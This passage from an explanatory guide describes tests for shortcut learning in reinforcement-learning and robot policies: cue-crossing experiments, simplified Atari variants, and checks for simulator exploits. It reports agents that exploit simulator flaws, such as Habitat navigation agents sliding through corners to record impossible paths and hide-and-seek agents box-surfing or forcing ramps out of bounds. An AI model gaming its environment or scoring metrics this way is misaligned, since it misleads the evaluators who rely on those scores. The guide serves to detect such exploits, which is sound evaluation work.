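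To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents on a red line against a green line, which reveals the grid they rely on. The agents' choice of grid accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from this arbitrary choice.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A team that trains one policy could get such an outlier, so it should run the cue-crossing test on the exact policy it intends to use.

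Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross or a black ring. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either, within 200 steps.

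Brown and Young also found that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, so a tester may not need to run every pair. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another, it was still attracted to features of the first. The list of suspected cues should therefore include those from earlier stages of training.

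### Changing one cause at a time

A cue-crossing test is a controlled experiment. The DeepMind report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a T-shaped maze, where an agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor was grass when the pill was on one side and sand when it was on the other. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

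Both agents nearly always found the pill in mazes like agent A's. In such mazes, the researchers then randomly chose whether to move the pill to the other side, without changing the floor. In a separate intervention, they set the floor at random. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| Measurement (left / right) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the pill's side in ordinary mazes | 99.6% / 98.7% | 99.6% / 99.6% |
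| Goes to the pill's side when the researchers set it | 53.6% / 47.3% | 99.6% / 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that usually matches the floor when the researchers set the floor | 99.6% / 98.7% | 51.5% / 49.7% |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. The first two rows differ because they answer different questions. The first gives an ordinary conditional probability, P(left | pill left). The second gives the probability after an intervention, written with "do":

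P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f)

In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor. The intervention breaks that link, so the formula weights each floor by its overall frequency of one half. Agent A almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so the formula gives about ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, close to the measured 53.6 percent.

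The cue can also be the agent's own position. In another of the report's mazes, a tile at the start shows which way to turn at the end, and the agent can see only adjacent squares. An agent without memory solved this maze almost perfectly by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in only 10.7 percent of runs after one kind of tile and 0.4 percent after the other. An agent with memory still succeeded in 99.6 percent of runs.

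This is the same kind of habit as the one in the icy maze described earlier. *Breaking Habits* contrasts it with failures that appear when the rewards, observations or physics change. A suite of cue-crossing tests should therefore include a few pushes as well as changes to the scene.

### Removing a sensor or input

A tester can check whether a task really requires a particular input, such as camera images, by training a simple baseline without it. If the baseline scores as well as the full agent, a high score doesn't show that the agent used the input.

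In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car and look at it. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compares agents built for this task with programs that read only the question. One of these programs finds the most similar question in the training data and gives that question's most common answer.

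| System | Accuracy starting 10 steps from the object | Accuracy starting 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, trained by imitation and reinforcement learning | 50.2% | 40.8% |
| NMC, trained by imitation and reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 44.3% |
| Nearest training question, no camera | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 17.2% | 17.2% |

Another question-only program, a simple classifier that averages the words of the question, did even better. It beat every agent except NMC starting 10 steps away. This was mostly because only 6 of the 933 test questions had not appeared in training, and some answers were much more common than others.

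These results show that the benchmark's scores could not separate agents that used their cameras from agents that guessed, but they don't prove that the agents ignored their cameras. Even a model that received the last five images from an ideal route scored only about 56 percent, so seeing the object brought little advantage. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) respond in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* that answer accuracy alone is not enough, because a blind agent may answer well while moving at random. They therefore also measure how much closer the agent gets to the object.

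To test a finished policy, the tester can remove an input without retraining, as in the Pong experiment with the invisible opponent. As in that experiment, the score may drop just because the altered input is unfamiliar, so a wrong but realistic input is often better. For example, the tester can give a robot the instruction for another task in the same scene and see which task it attempts.

### A shortcut rate for robots that follow instructions

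In October 2026, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues turned this kind of mismatch into a standard measurement in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They studied robot policies that learned from demonstrations to follow written instructions, but the same test works for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Suppose task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B. The crossed cases pair the instruction for task A with cue B, and the instruction for task B with cue A. The shortcut rate is the percentage of all crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. No episode can count as both a success and a shortcut, so subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of crossed episodes that failed in some other way.

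In one experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up one of two bowls, and the cue was the camera's viewpoint. Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut if, when the gripper first closed, it was closer to the wrong bowl. The table gives averages over three training seeds, and its last column can be calculated from the previous two.

| Policy | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Other failures |
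|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

π0 and SmolVLA both have low success rates on the crossed pairs, so success alone doesn't show how their failures differ. π0 almost always goes for the bowl that matches the viewpoint, like policy B in the invented example, while SmolVLA never does and fails in some other way, like policy C. *PerturBot* (2026) adds that even a rising success rate can mislead, because a policy may have improved by using its shortcut more consistently.

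Cues can also reinforce one another. On a real robot, the researchers paired each target with a cup colour and measured a shortcut rate of 17.5 percent for SmolVLA-V1. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the two targets, the rate rose to 100 percent. The difference is large, although these figures come from one trained policy per condition and 20 trials per combination. A policy that passes a test of one cue may therefore still fail when several cues accompany the same target.

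A single crossing can also leave two explanations open. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six such policies after swapping the requested object with another. Five reached almost exclusively for the place where the object had been in training, and the sixth, π0.5, usually did too. The policies might have recognised the scene and repeated its usual task, or connected the object's name with a place, and both explanations predict the same movement.

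The researchers therefore kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three policies went to the location from the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the requested object had been in its own training task, so they used the instruction only to select a familiar location.

Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their scoring. After the swap, π0.5 seemed to reach the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. But in two of the five tasks, the object was now where another task's target had been in training, so a policy could reach it by repeating that task. Excluding these cases reduced the count to 29. The goal's new position should not coincide with another cue on the list.

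### How reliable a cue must be

A cue can become a shortcut even if it sometimes fails in training. In a bookshelf task described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement was more common with one background colour, but not exclusive to it. In tests with the background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the robot succeeded only 44 percent of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall.

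In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of a cue directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually need code. The cue was an irrelevant instruction about how to format the answer. To measure the shortcut, they compared how often the model searched the web on maths problems with and without the cue.

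| Share of training examples with the cue that went with search | Extra searches, DeepMath problems (percentage points) | Extra searches, GSM8K problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80 percent and largely gone at 70. A model trained without the cue showed differences of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the small values in the last two rows are probably weak evidence of the shortcut.

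Each row comes from a single training run with the same cue, so 80 percent is not a general threshold, and results differ in other experiments. In CoinRun, a cue that held in 98 percent of levels produced far fewer wrong-goal failures than one that always held. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training still produced agents that went to the usual corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training mazes. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese, separating the two in about 1 percent of mazes was enough. A tester therefore shouldn't drop a cue from the list just because it sometimes failed in training.

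Yang and colleagues also found that the shortcut formed only for a tool the model had learned to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent in training, and cues paired with those questions triggered unnecessary searches. Cues paired with maths problems, on which accuracy hardly improved, had little effect on its use of Python. If this also holds for control policies, a policy that passes a cue-crossing test early in training could fail it later, once it is more capable. Repeating the test on the final checkpoint guards against this.

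### Cues nobody thought to vary

A cue-crossing test can find only the cues that someone thought to vary. A language model can suggest more. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes giving a model some mazes and the paths a mouse took through them, then asking how the policy might fail elsewhere. The model's suggestions included moving the cheese and adding fake cheeses. These are sensible, but a person who knew the maze generator would probably have thought of them too.

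Testers can also detect some shortcuts without knowing which cue the agent uses. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill was enough to show that agent A was not following it, while identifying the floor as the cause could be much harder. Placing the goal at random, independently of everything else in the scene, separates it from every cue that does not move with it, including cues the testers have not listed.

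Moving the goal doesn't expose reliance on cues that move with it. If the cheese always sits on a dish and the generator moves them together, a policy that follows the dish will pass however many positions the tester tries. The same is true of the goal's colour, its size on screen or a shadow beneath it. To reveal such a shortcut, the tester has to think of changing the goal object itself or removing what surrounds it.

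## Testing on easier versions of the task

A simplification test can reveal a shortcut even when nobody has identified the cue it relies on. The tester makes the training task easier and runs the policy again without retraining it. If a driving policy crashes after the tester adds fog and heavy traffic, the task may just have become too hard. If it crashes after the tester removes most of the traffic, added difficulty can't explain the failure, but a shortcut might.

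The test is fair only if the intended way of doing the task still works. For example, adding a lift to a building makes the top floor easier to reach, but a policy trained without a lift has not learned to use one. If the stairs remain, the policy should do at least as well as before.

### Building an easier game by overwriting memory

Atari games come without source code, so researchers can't simply rewrite their rules. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play.

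One of its variants makes the opponent in Pong easier to beat. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. The tool does this in four steps:

1. Find where the game stores the height of the opponent's paddle. The value appears in memory cells 21 and 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.
2. Compare the ball's current position with its previous one to see which way it is moving.
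3. If the ball is moving towards the agent, write into cell 21 the height the opponent's paddle had when it last touched the ball.
4. If the ball is moving towards the opponent, leave the cell alone, so that the opponent plays normally.

A policy that tracks the ball should do at least as well as before, while one that uses the shortcut described earlier, copying the height of the opponent's paddle, will now stop in the wrong place. The ball and both paddles are still on screen in their usual colours, so this is a cleaner test than hiding the opponent.

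Other variants include:

- **Freeway:** the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The cars can stand still, drive in line at the same speed or all have the same colour.
- **Frostbite:** the player jumps between ice floes, which stay in place instead of drifting.
- **Kangaroo:** the player climbs to the top of the screen to rescue a young kangaroo, with no monkeys or falling coconuts in the way.
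- **Seaquest:** the player's submarine never runs out of oxygen.

### The performance-change score

In the 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 10 million frames and averaged the results over three training seeds. At least three people also played each game. The table shows average scores.

| Variant | PPO, original → variant | PPO trained on the variant | People, original → variant |
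|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 → 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |

Raw scores are hard to compare across games. The fall in Pong, from 16.0 to −12.6, would be a change of −179 percent, which means little when scores can be negative. The performance-change score, which Blüml and colleagues used in their 2025 study, first subtracts what an agent would earn by pressing buttons at random:

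PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the policy's score, R is the random agent's score, and the subscripts refer to the modified and original games. A PC of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the policy has lost all of its advantage over random play. Random play scored −20.1 in the modified Pong. If it scores the same in the original, then PC = (7.5 − 36.1) / 36.1 = −0.79, so the policy has lost 79 percent of its advantage.

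Each version needs its own random score because a modification can change how many points random play earns. Suppose a policy scores 550 in the original, where random play earns 50, and 450 in an easier version, where random play earns 350. The raw score has fallen by only 18 percent, but the policy's advantage over random play has shrunk from 500 points to 100, so PC is −0.8. Using the original random score for both versions would give −0.2 and understate the loss.

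The score has no upper limit. In Kangaroo, people's PC was about +4.2 if random play scores zero in both versions, as it did in the variant. A plain average over games can mislead because one such result can offset falls in several others.

### The 2025 HackAtari study

Blüml and colleagues applied this test to many more agents and people. Their paper lists 32 variations across 17 games, although elsewhere it gives the total as 30. They tested people on 15 games and analysed results from 128 of the 160 who completed the study, although another passage gives 134. Neither difference is large enough to affect the main comparison.

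Participants always played the original game first, and a screen described the modification to them. The agents received no such explanation and no further training.

Six kinds of agent learned from screen images, and four others received information about the objects on screen. Of those four, two saw simplified images that marked where the objects were, one was a neural network that took object properties as input, and one was SCoBots, the kind of readable policy that first revealed the Pong shortcut. The study's poster gives each agent's average drop in performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

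| Agent | Input | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Screen image | −1.3 |
| M-DQN | Screen image | −1.4 |
| C51 | Screen image | −1.4 |
| i-DQN | Screen image | −1.0 |
| PPO | Screen image | −1.2 |
| IMPALA | Screen image | −0.5 |
| Binary masks | Simplified image | −0.7 |
| Planes | Simplified image | −0.6 |
| OC-NN | Object properties | −0.6 |
| SCoBots | Object properties | −0.2 |

Every kind of agent got worse on average. IMPALA lost least among those that saw the ordinary screen, and the object-based agents generally lost less than the others. But these drops are absolute, and an agent that starts with a lower score has fewer points to lose, so SCoBots' small drop doesn't prove that it kept a larger share of its ability.

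People generally coped with the changes, and in many games their scores rose. In MsPacman, however, people also got worse. HackAtari's variant of that game moves the player to a different maze, which isn't obviously easier. The poster therefore separates "strict simplification" from "no difficulty change". Only a failure on a strict simplification supports the argument that difficulty can't be the cause.

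The human results are also weaker evidence of difficulty than they appear, because playing the original first gave people practice. In the 2024 experiments, people's Freeway scores rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars were made the same colour, which shouldn't make the road easier to cross. Practice or chance could explain that gain. The small 2024 sample also improved in the new MsPacman maze, the opposite of the 2025 result.

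What people find easy also depends on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), people solved a game in about 2 minutes, but took more than 20 after the researchers removed familiar visual cues. An agent trained only on one game has none of this background knowledge. People can show that a variant is playable, but comparing their performance with an agent's doesn't separate the effect of a shortcut from that of people's prior experience.

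### Whether a drop shows a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the drops reveal shortcuts. But the drops could also occur because unfamiliar images disrupt the network that processes them, whatever rule the policy has learned.

PPO agents can perform much worse when a game looks different, even if the task is the same. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) shifted the whole picture slightly in ten Atari games, without cutting off any of the action or changing the task. PPO agents that learned from images lost 88 percent of their performance. In the 2024 Freeway test, PPO's score also fell by about a fifth when only the colours of the cars changed.

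Results from object-based agents partly answer this objection. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given object positions were unaffected by colour changes, as expected, but still failed on many changes to the gameplay, so unfamiliar colours can't explain those failures.

But a list of positions can also be unfamiliar. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the scene, two kinds of agent that received positions measured from a fixed point on the screen lost 44 and 50 percent. They then retrained the simpler of the two networks on positions measured from the player's character. Its loss from the shift fell to 5 percent, and its loss on ten HackAtari variants fell from 62 to 7 percent. Most of its failure on those variants therefore came from learning what to do at particular places on the screen. This is a shortcut in a broad sense, but it is a very different fault from following the wrong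 object.

Large drops aren't universal either. In the same test, the PPO agents that learned from images lost only 7 percent on the ten variants. Some of those variants, such as added gravity in Breakout, were not simplifications. The figure is also an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it could leave out a collapse in one or two games. A tester should report each variant separately.

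A drop can also mean that the policy never learned part of the task. In Kangaroo, players can earn points by punching monkeys, and PPO scored zero once the monkeys and coconuts were removed. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had not learned to reach the top because they had never received the reward for doing so in training. The zero suggests that the agents' original score came from something other than reaching the top. Counting completed levels in the original game would have shown this more directly.

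More recent results leave the dispute open. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games in editable code and tested PPO agents on modified versions of 15 of them. Scores fell on most modifications, including both simplifications and changes that only replaced the pictures of objects, so an average over all modifications can't distinguish between the two interpretations.

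The Pong case is stronger evidence than the average because the shortcut predicts a specific mistake. PPO trained on the variant scored 18.1, so an agent can learn to win it from the screen. To test the explanation, a tester could log the heights of the ball and both paddles. A policy that copies its opponent should stop its paddle level with the motionless one, but there is no reason to expect that match if the changed picture has merely disrupted the network.

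### Validating a simplification without a human study

A team with no budget for a human study can use the simulator to check that a variant is easier and to test the other explanations for a drop in performance.

1. **Replay successful runs.** Record the actions from episodes the policy completed in the original, then repeat them in the easier version with the same random events. If the tester has only removed obstacles, they should still work. This check suits changes that leave the rest of the scene as it was.

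2. **Run a reference policy.** A scripted controller or planner that follows the intended rule should do at least as well in the easier version, without any adjustment.

3. **Run a random policy in both versions.** Use its scores to calculate the performance change. If the variant removes a source of reward, compare success rates as well.

4. **Add a cosmetic control.** Change the picture by a similar amount without making the task easier or moving a suspected cue. If the policy fails there too, the failure on the simplification may be visual.

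5. **Train a new policy on the easier version if possible.** Success shows that the variant is learnable from the policy's observations. Failure is ambiguous, because removing enemies can also remove the rewards that guide learning, as it may have done in Kangaroo.

6. **Compare the same layouts in pairs.** Suppose that in 200 layouts, the policy passes the original but fails the easier version in 30 and does the reverse in 4. The 30 are the episodes to examine. If the policy or the environment is random, run the original twice as well, to see how often results differ by chance.

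An edit to the simulator can change more than the tester intended. Delfosse and colleagues warn in *JAXtari* that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes the comparison ambiguous. To check their rebuilt games, they had one language model extract the rules from the manuals and another compare them with the code, looking for missing rules and for code that no rule explained. People then played the original and rebuilt games side by side. In Frostbite, the second model flagged code that let players reverse the ice without penalty once their igloo was complete, and the people playing confirmed that the original game allows this too. Testers can use the same two-way comparison on a modified simulator.

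Derstroff and colleagues give a useful example for a control task, a game called Tag. The agent steers and accelerates a player around a square arena to catch a fleeing target among five moving distractors, which differ from the target only in type. Agents trained with five distractors then played with none, one, five or ten. A policy that simply chases the target should do as well with no distractors as with five. The best agent caught about 22 targets in 500 steps whatever the number of distractors.

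Another kind of agent caught only 1.8 targets even in the normal game. Its score had little room to fall, so a small drop would not show that the policy was robust. Simplification tests are informative only for policies that already do the original task well.

Removing an object can also cause a problem if the network has a fixed number of input slots, because the empty slot may contain values that did not occur in training. It may be safer to leave the distractors in the arena but place them far from the target, in positions used in training.

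The tester can also make the task easier by slowing the target down. A scripted controller that steers towards the target should then catch at least as many targets as it did at the original speed. If the trained policy catches fewer than before, it may be aiming a fixed distance ahead of the target instead of reacting to its speed. The tester can check this by measuring where the policy passes the target.

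A simple way to make a navigation task easier is to remove a wall. Every old route remains open, so the shortest path can't get longer. But SPL, the score based on path length, can fall even if the agent walks exactly as before. If removing the wall shortens the best path from 12 m to 8 m and the agent still walks 12 m, its SPL drops from 1 to 0.67. The tester should therefore treat a lower success rate or a longer walk as the sign of trouble, not a lower SPL.

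Starting the agent closer to the goal also makes the task easier, but the new start should be off its usual route. If an agent without memory starts halfway along a route it already completes, it will finish the route. If it starts two squares from the goal in an unfamiliar part of the maze and wanders away, it may have learned the route instead of the goal.

A policy can pass these tests and still rely on a shortcut that works in the easier version. The mouse that always runs to the top right corner will do very well in a maze with fewer walls if the cheese is still in that corner. The tester needs to remove walls and also move the cheese, preferably to a place in plain view only a few steps from the start.

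## Checking whether the policy exploits the simulator

None of the tests described so far checks the simulator's physics. A policy could pass them all, reaching the right goal in every layout, and still depend on a movement that no real robot can make. The best-studied case is a group of navigation agents that slid along walls.

### How agents slid along walls in Habitat

Habitat is a simulator in which agents navigate scanned 3D buildings. In its 2019 competition, an agent had to reach a point whose distance and direction it knew, by turning on the spot or moving forward 0.25 m at a time. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that trained agents exploited the way Habitat handled collisions:

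1. The agent, already touching an obstacle, moves forward at an angle to it.
2. Habitat doesn't stop the agent. It lets the agent slide along the surface, and near a corner the slide can carry the agent around it.
3. Habitat compares the agent's positions before and after the step and adds the straight-line distance between them to the path length.
4. If the agent has slid around a corner, that straight line runs through the wall.

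The agent therefore makes progress by colliding, and the recorded path can be shorter than any route a robot could take. The real robot in the study stopped when it touched something.

Sliding was a deliberate feature. Game engines use it because it makes characters easier for people to steer. Kadian and colleagues list several other simulators that allowed it, including DeepMind Lab and AI2-THOR.

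### Matched runs in simulation and on a robot

To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues scanned a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine policies on five routes per arrangement, three times each, both in Habitat and in the real room on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took under a minute.

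They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the policies. With sᵢ and rᵢ as policy i's scores in simulation and reality, and s̄ and r̄ as the averages, it is:

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

A value near 1 means that a policy that does better in simulation also tends to do better on the robot.

| | 2019 settings | Best settings found |
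|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL, the path-length score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The researchers had tested combinations of sliding (on or off) and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was sliding off with no movement error. The 2019 settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from switching sliding off.

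The size of the improvement is less certain. With nine policies, a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest correlation on these same nine policies, which tends to inflate the result. With sliding on, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so there was little variation from which to estimate a correlation.

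### Which policies lost most without sliding

Six of the nine policies trained with sliding off and three with it on. Each row of the table averages the published SPL scores of three policies that received different camera data. Gibson is a set of scanned homes and offices, more cluttered than the laboratory.

| Training settings | Gibson, sliding on → off | Laboratory replica, sliding on → off | Real robot |
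|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding off, movement error 0.5 | 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Sliding off, movement error 1.0 | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sliding on, no movement error | 0.61 → 0.34 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.61 |

In Gibson, the three policies trained with sliding lost the most, 0.27 on average. Those trained without it still lost 0.12 and 0.23, so part of the drop occurs because navigation is harder when every collision stops the agent. The table also can't isolate the effect of training with sliding, because these three policies were also trained without movement error. That difference could matter a lot, since changing only the movement error nearly doubled the loss among the other six.

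In this one room, the robot's policies trained with sliding did as well on average as the better of the other two groups. That result is milder than the warning in AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the page for the following year's competition, that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world".

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) later made a cleaner comparison in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* They trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph and changed only the sliding setting. The table gives success rates for two of their networks: a small one trained entirely by reinforcement learning, and DEBiT, which had already learned to work out the relative position of two views.

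| Training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding, tested with it | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without it | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without it | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained without sliding, tested without it | 31.7% | 81.7% |

In the last row, a network of the same design as DEBiT succeeds 81.7 percent of the time without sliding, so the harder task explains roughly 9 points of DEBiT's fall from 90.5 percent. The remaining 22 points come from what the agent learned with sliding on. Most of its failures were timeouts, and Monaci and colleagues think agents of this kind got stuck because they had learned to slide along obstacles.

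The small network gave the opposite result. Even when tested without sliding, the policy trained with sliding beat the one trained without it. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely sees the goal, so it never learns to recognise it. A policy can therefore depend on a simulator flaw, as the drop from 83.6 to 54.6 percent shows, and still have learned useful skills.

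### Why SPL hides an impossible path

SPL cannot exceed 1, even if the agent's recorded path length p is less than the shortest walkable length ℓ. If ℓ is 10 m and an agent that cuts through corners records 9 m, its score is 10 / max(9, 10) = 1, the same as for a legitimate run along the shortest path.

Testers should therefore log the uncapped ratio p/ℓ, which is 0.9 here. A value slightly below 1 can be innocent, because an agent may stop a little short of the goal. If d is the walkable distance still left when it stops, every legitimate path satisfies:

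p + d ≥ ℓ

An agent that stops 0.1 m from the goal after 9 m has p + d = 9.1 m, which is impossible when ℓ is 10 m. Small violations can come from rounding in the map, so the alarm needs a tolerance. Reporting the lowest ratio and the share of episodes below 1, as well as the average, also helps.

This check misses an agent that slides along a straight wall, because the agent gains from the collision without taking an impossible route. Logging collisions and steps in which the agent moves in a direction it isn't facing will reveal the sliding. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out that the usual measures of success, efficiency and route accuracy don't show whether an agent touched anything.

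### What simulators do now

The 2020 Habitat competition turned off sliding for point navigation, and *ObjectNav Revisited* describes the same change for object navigation. The winning point-navigation entry succeeded in only 28 percent of episodes. But the organisers had also removed the agent's position sensor and added errors to its movements and camera images, so the 28 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of turning off sliding.

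Habitat's default did not change with the competition. Monaci and colleagues found in 2025 that sliding was still on unless a developer turned it off. Of the six published navigation codebases they checked, five turned it off and FGPrompt left it on. FGPrompt contained a configuration file with the setting off, but nothing appeared to use that file, and the researchers had to run the code to be sure. Habitat's reference page, *esp::sim::SimulatorConfiguration struct*, describes the setting without giving its default, so the safest approach is to print the value from the running simulator and save it with the results.

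Researchers still differ on whether to let agents slide along obstacles. *GG-Nav* (2026) and *InJePA* (2026), both from October, report tests in Habitat with sliding turned on. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes a new simulator that rejects moves into obstacles but then slides the agent along them. According to *NavMorph* (2025), sliding is allowed in R2R-CE but not in RxR-CE, two common benchmarks for following written directions. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing agents on these benchmarks depend substantially on the simulator's contact rules.

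### Surfing boxes, lost ramps and a humanoid off its feet

Physics engines that calculate forces also have flaws. Dharna and colleagues collected several from the hide-and-seek game with the box-surfing seekers. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The developers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the boundary and out of the seekers' reach.

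Position records would show the lost ramp overlapping a wall and then lying off the map. A contact log would show the surfing, but an energy check might miss it because the seeker's simulated motor supplies the energy.

By contrast, the humanoid that slid on its hips did something physically possible, and its policy might work just as well in another physics engine. Its developers had assumed that a foot could not stay off the ground for a whole episode. If the sliding is a fault, it comes from the missing height limit.

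### Physical-consistency alarms

A physical-consistency alarm flags events that the simulated machine should not be able to cause. The checks below need data from every physics step, because a policy usually acts only once every several steps.

| Alarm | Exploit it can reveal | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two solid bodies overlap by more than a set depth | Ramp forced through a wall | Soft contacts, which allow slight overlap |
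| A body is outside the map or below the floor | Lost ramp, endless running | A hole in a scanned map |
| The agent drives itself forward with no ground contact | Box surfing | A jump, or a flying robot |
| Energy rises by more than the work done on the system | Objects flung by a faulty contact | A coarse time step |

For the energy alarm, let E be the total kinetic and potential energy and W the work done by motors and other outside forces during a step. The unexplained gain is:

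g = E(t + Δt) − E(t) − W

Friction makes g negative, so only a clearly positive value is suspicious. The tolerance for positive values should come from runs with a trusted controller, because simulators make errors even when nothing is wrong. They approximate motion in small time steps, and the resulting errors can be large. For example, *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) reports that the energy of Acrobot, a standard two-link pendulum task, could not be recovered from its motion at the task's normal time step of 0.2 seconds.

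Simulator faults can also make a good policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes robot arms that put an object down correctly, after which the simulator throws it out of place. The paper traces this to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, a widely used physics engine, that makes the engine register a false contact. The launch takes a single physics step, between two video frames, so a viewer sees the object fly off but not the cause. The paper's tool, SIMUGUARD, flags any object that leaves a contact faster than gravity or the robot's touch could cause. It then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulation parameter changed.

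### Running the policy under different physics

Alarms cover only the faults someone has thought of. Running the same policy under different physics can reveal others, because an exploit often depends on details that a real skill can tolerate. It makes sense to start with small changes:

1. **Repeat the original run.** Use the same random seed and check that the result is identical. If it isn't, measure how much results vary by chance before changing anything.

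2. **Halve the time step, but let the policy act as often as before.** If the simulator takes four steps of 5 milliseconds between actions, use eight steps of 2.5. Otherwise the policy acts twice as often, which is a different task.

3. **Change one contact setting at a time.** Turn sliding off, or vary friction and contact stiffness within the range that a real surface might have.

4. **Use another physics engine.** Match the robot's masses, joint limits, motor strength and sensor delays first. Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warns that parameters fitted to real measurements in one simulator may not suit another.

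In each case, the policy should choose its actions again as it runs. If a fixed list of actions is replayed instead, tiny differences build up and the policy can't correct for them, so even a sound policy's actions may fail.

*UniLab* (2026) shows that a policy's performance can differ little between physics engines. Its developers trained policies in each of two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and ran every policy in both. They kept the reward formula from training so that a different formula could not affect the scores. Between engines, the average error in joint position changed by at most 3 mm for a dance, 5.3 mm for a shuttle run and 18.9 mm for a flip off a wall.

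A large drop in performance is harder to interpret, because it may come from a small mismatch that is easy to fix. *SimEX* (2026) describes a coding agent that developed robot skills in one simulator, with a separately built simulator standing in for the real robot. The skills almost always failed in the second simulator at first, but improved sharply after a single trial run and one repair.

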